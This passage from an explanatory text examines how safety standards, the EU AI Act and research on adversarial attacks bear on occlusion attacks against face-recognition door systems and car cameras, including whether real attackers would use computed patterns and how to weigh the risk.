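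A similar contract for the factory door would need an upper limit on an impostor's score that holds whatever she wears. None of the certified patch defences covered earlier provides such a limit for faces.

### What standards and law require

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage guide to building a safety case for a machine-learning component. In the second stage, developers set performance requirements, which state what the model must do, and robustness requirements, which state the range of conditions in which it must do so. Shahbeigi and colleagues want to combine the two, as in the requirement for the door.

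In their proposal, Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 factors that can degrade a car camera's picture. They sort the factors into five groups, which have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations. Combining all five groups would produce more than 80 million situations, so developers have to choose which ones to test. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the method for choosing them to later work.

Car makers also have several international standards. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't read a sign because the sun is behind it. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements, training data, testing and the argument that connects them.

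ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, engineers list possible attacks and rate each by its harm and its feasibility, based on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it needs. McAfee's strip of tape on a speed-limit sign would rate as very feasible. None of these standards sets a maximum success rate for occlusion attacks, so a company that follows them all must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

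In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers errors caused by the surroundings, such as a fallen branch, and inputs designed to make a model err, such as a sticker with a computed pattern.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include biometrics and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A watchlist system bought in 2026 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for some time, although public authorities face additional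 requirements.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives European standards bodies time to write detailed technical standards. A company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

Article 15 probably won't apply to the factory door, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only verify that someone is who she claims to be. It also largely doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Article 15 applies more clearly to a police watchlist than to either of this section's examples.

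### Between chance and intrusion

The split between safety and security standards can leave a gap. A safety team may treat a sticker on a stop sign as a kind of dirt and estimate how often it occurs. A security team may look for someone breaking into the car's computers, which a sticker attack doesn't involve. Both teams can follow their own standards correctly without asking what happens if someone chooses a sticker to mislead the car's perception system.

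The list by Shahbeigi and colleagues separates obstructions from malicious attacks in the same way. Obstructions have three levels and belong to the group for wear and use, while malicious attacks are a yes-or-no item in the group for interactions with other systems. The grids combine factors only within a group, so no row contains both. Later stages of the method could combine them, but a "yes" for an attack would not specify which attack the engineers should test.

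A safety team also has to estimate risk differently for the two kinds of occlusion. Suppose one stop sign in 100,000 has a misleading sticker and there is thick fog 2 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, a car meets both at one sign in five million, and the team might reasonably ignore the combination. But an attacker can wait for fog, so the team needs to know how often fog occurs, which is about one week a year, and whether the car slows down in it.

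Testing accidental and adversarial occlusions together is a practical remedy. Vassilev and colleagues tested parked vehicles, trees, graffiti and adversarial patches in the same simulator, with the same stopping distance and pass mark. A safety team can weight the accidental cases by how often they occur, and a security team can look at the worst case an attacker could arrange. At the factory door, one test session could include both employees in ordinary glasses and testers in patterned ones.

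### Would a real attacker bother?

Some researchers doubt that attackers would use computed patterns at all. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed many papers on defences against small changes to a picture. In most of these papers, the attacker is given a random picture and may alter it only slightly. They couldn't find a real product or service for which an attacker would have to make an undetectable change.

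Attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can cover the number plate with fake mud. Gilmer and colleagues also argue that an impostor at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the 2016 glasses, because the disguise would fool the guard as well.

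An impostor doesn't need to look normal at an unguarded factory door, so the main advantage of eyeglass frames, that they attract little attention, hardly matters there. The owner should test printed photographs and masks before she pays anyone to compute an adversarial pattern.

A safety case should also consider what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes an ordinary error. Suppose a gang of 20 uses the same model as the door to compare its members' faces with those of all 500 employees. That makes 10,000 comparisons. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one member already passes as an employee. The gang can then steal that employee's badge. A defence that raises the false match rate would make this attack more likely to succeed.

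Later work on real attacks supports some of this scepticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mainly from MITRE's catalogue, and notes that researchers carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that researchers often attack a model on its own, whereas a real attacker has to get through a whole system.

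*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who used gradients, the calculations behind most computed patterns. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on network security. Neither paper is about cameras, and people who successfully dodge face recognition would rarely leave a record of it.

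The criticism applies most strongly to research on faint changes to stored pictures, and less to occlusion attacks, which are visible and work on real objects. Gilmer and colleagues themselves consider it realistic that people banned from an area might disguise themselves to get past both face recognition cameras and patrolling guards who don't know their faces. Unlike a ski mask, a pair of glasses might not attract the guards' attention.

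Optimised patterns can also reveal weaknesses that cause errors by accident, as McAfee's move from computed stickers to plain tape showed. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar weakness in a leading defence for handwritten-digit recognition. The defence had withstood many attempts to break it with faint changes, but drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error in a median of six tries. A scratch on a lens could have a similar effect.

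A successful attack doesn't prove that a system will fail by accident. No ordinary glasses have the colours of the 2016 frames, so an employer can't use the frames' success rate to estimate how often plain glasses will cause a false match.

The critics also disagree about how to weigh rare attacks. Gilmer and colleagues generally treat a model that makes more ordinary errors as less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, objects that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. In one comparison in the paper, a hardened model was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1 per cent of the pictures. Two intruders making three attempts each at the factory door would supply about 0.002 per cent.

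That calculation treats all errors as equally costly, which is unreasonable for a chemical store. Suppose hardening the model causes 2,500 extra false rejections a year and reduces each intruder's chance of success by 30 percentage points. With two intruders a year, hardening prevents an average of 0.6 break-ins a year. It is worthwhile if a break-in does more than about 4,200 times as much harm as making an employee try again.

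The owner can test for both kinds of weakness by having the same people try the door in plain frames, then in frames of the same shape with a pattern computed to fool the product, including its disguise checks. If both kinds of frames let impostors in, an honest employee in new glasses could accidentally open the door with a colleague's badge. If only the patterned frames work, the risk depends on whether anyone would bother to make them when they might get in by using a printed photograph or following the next employee.
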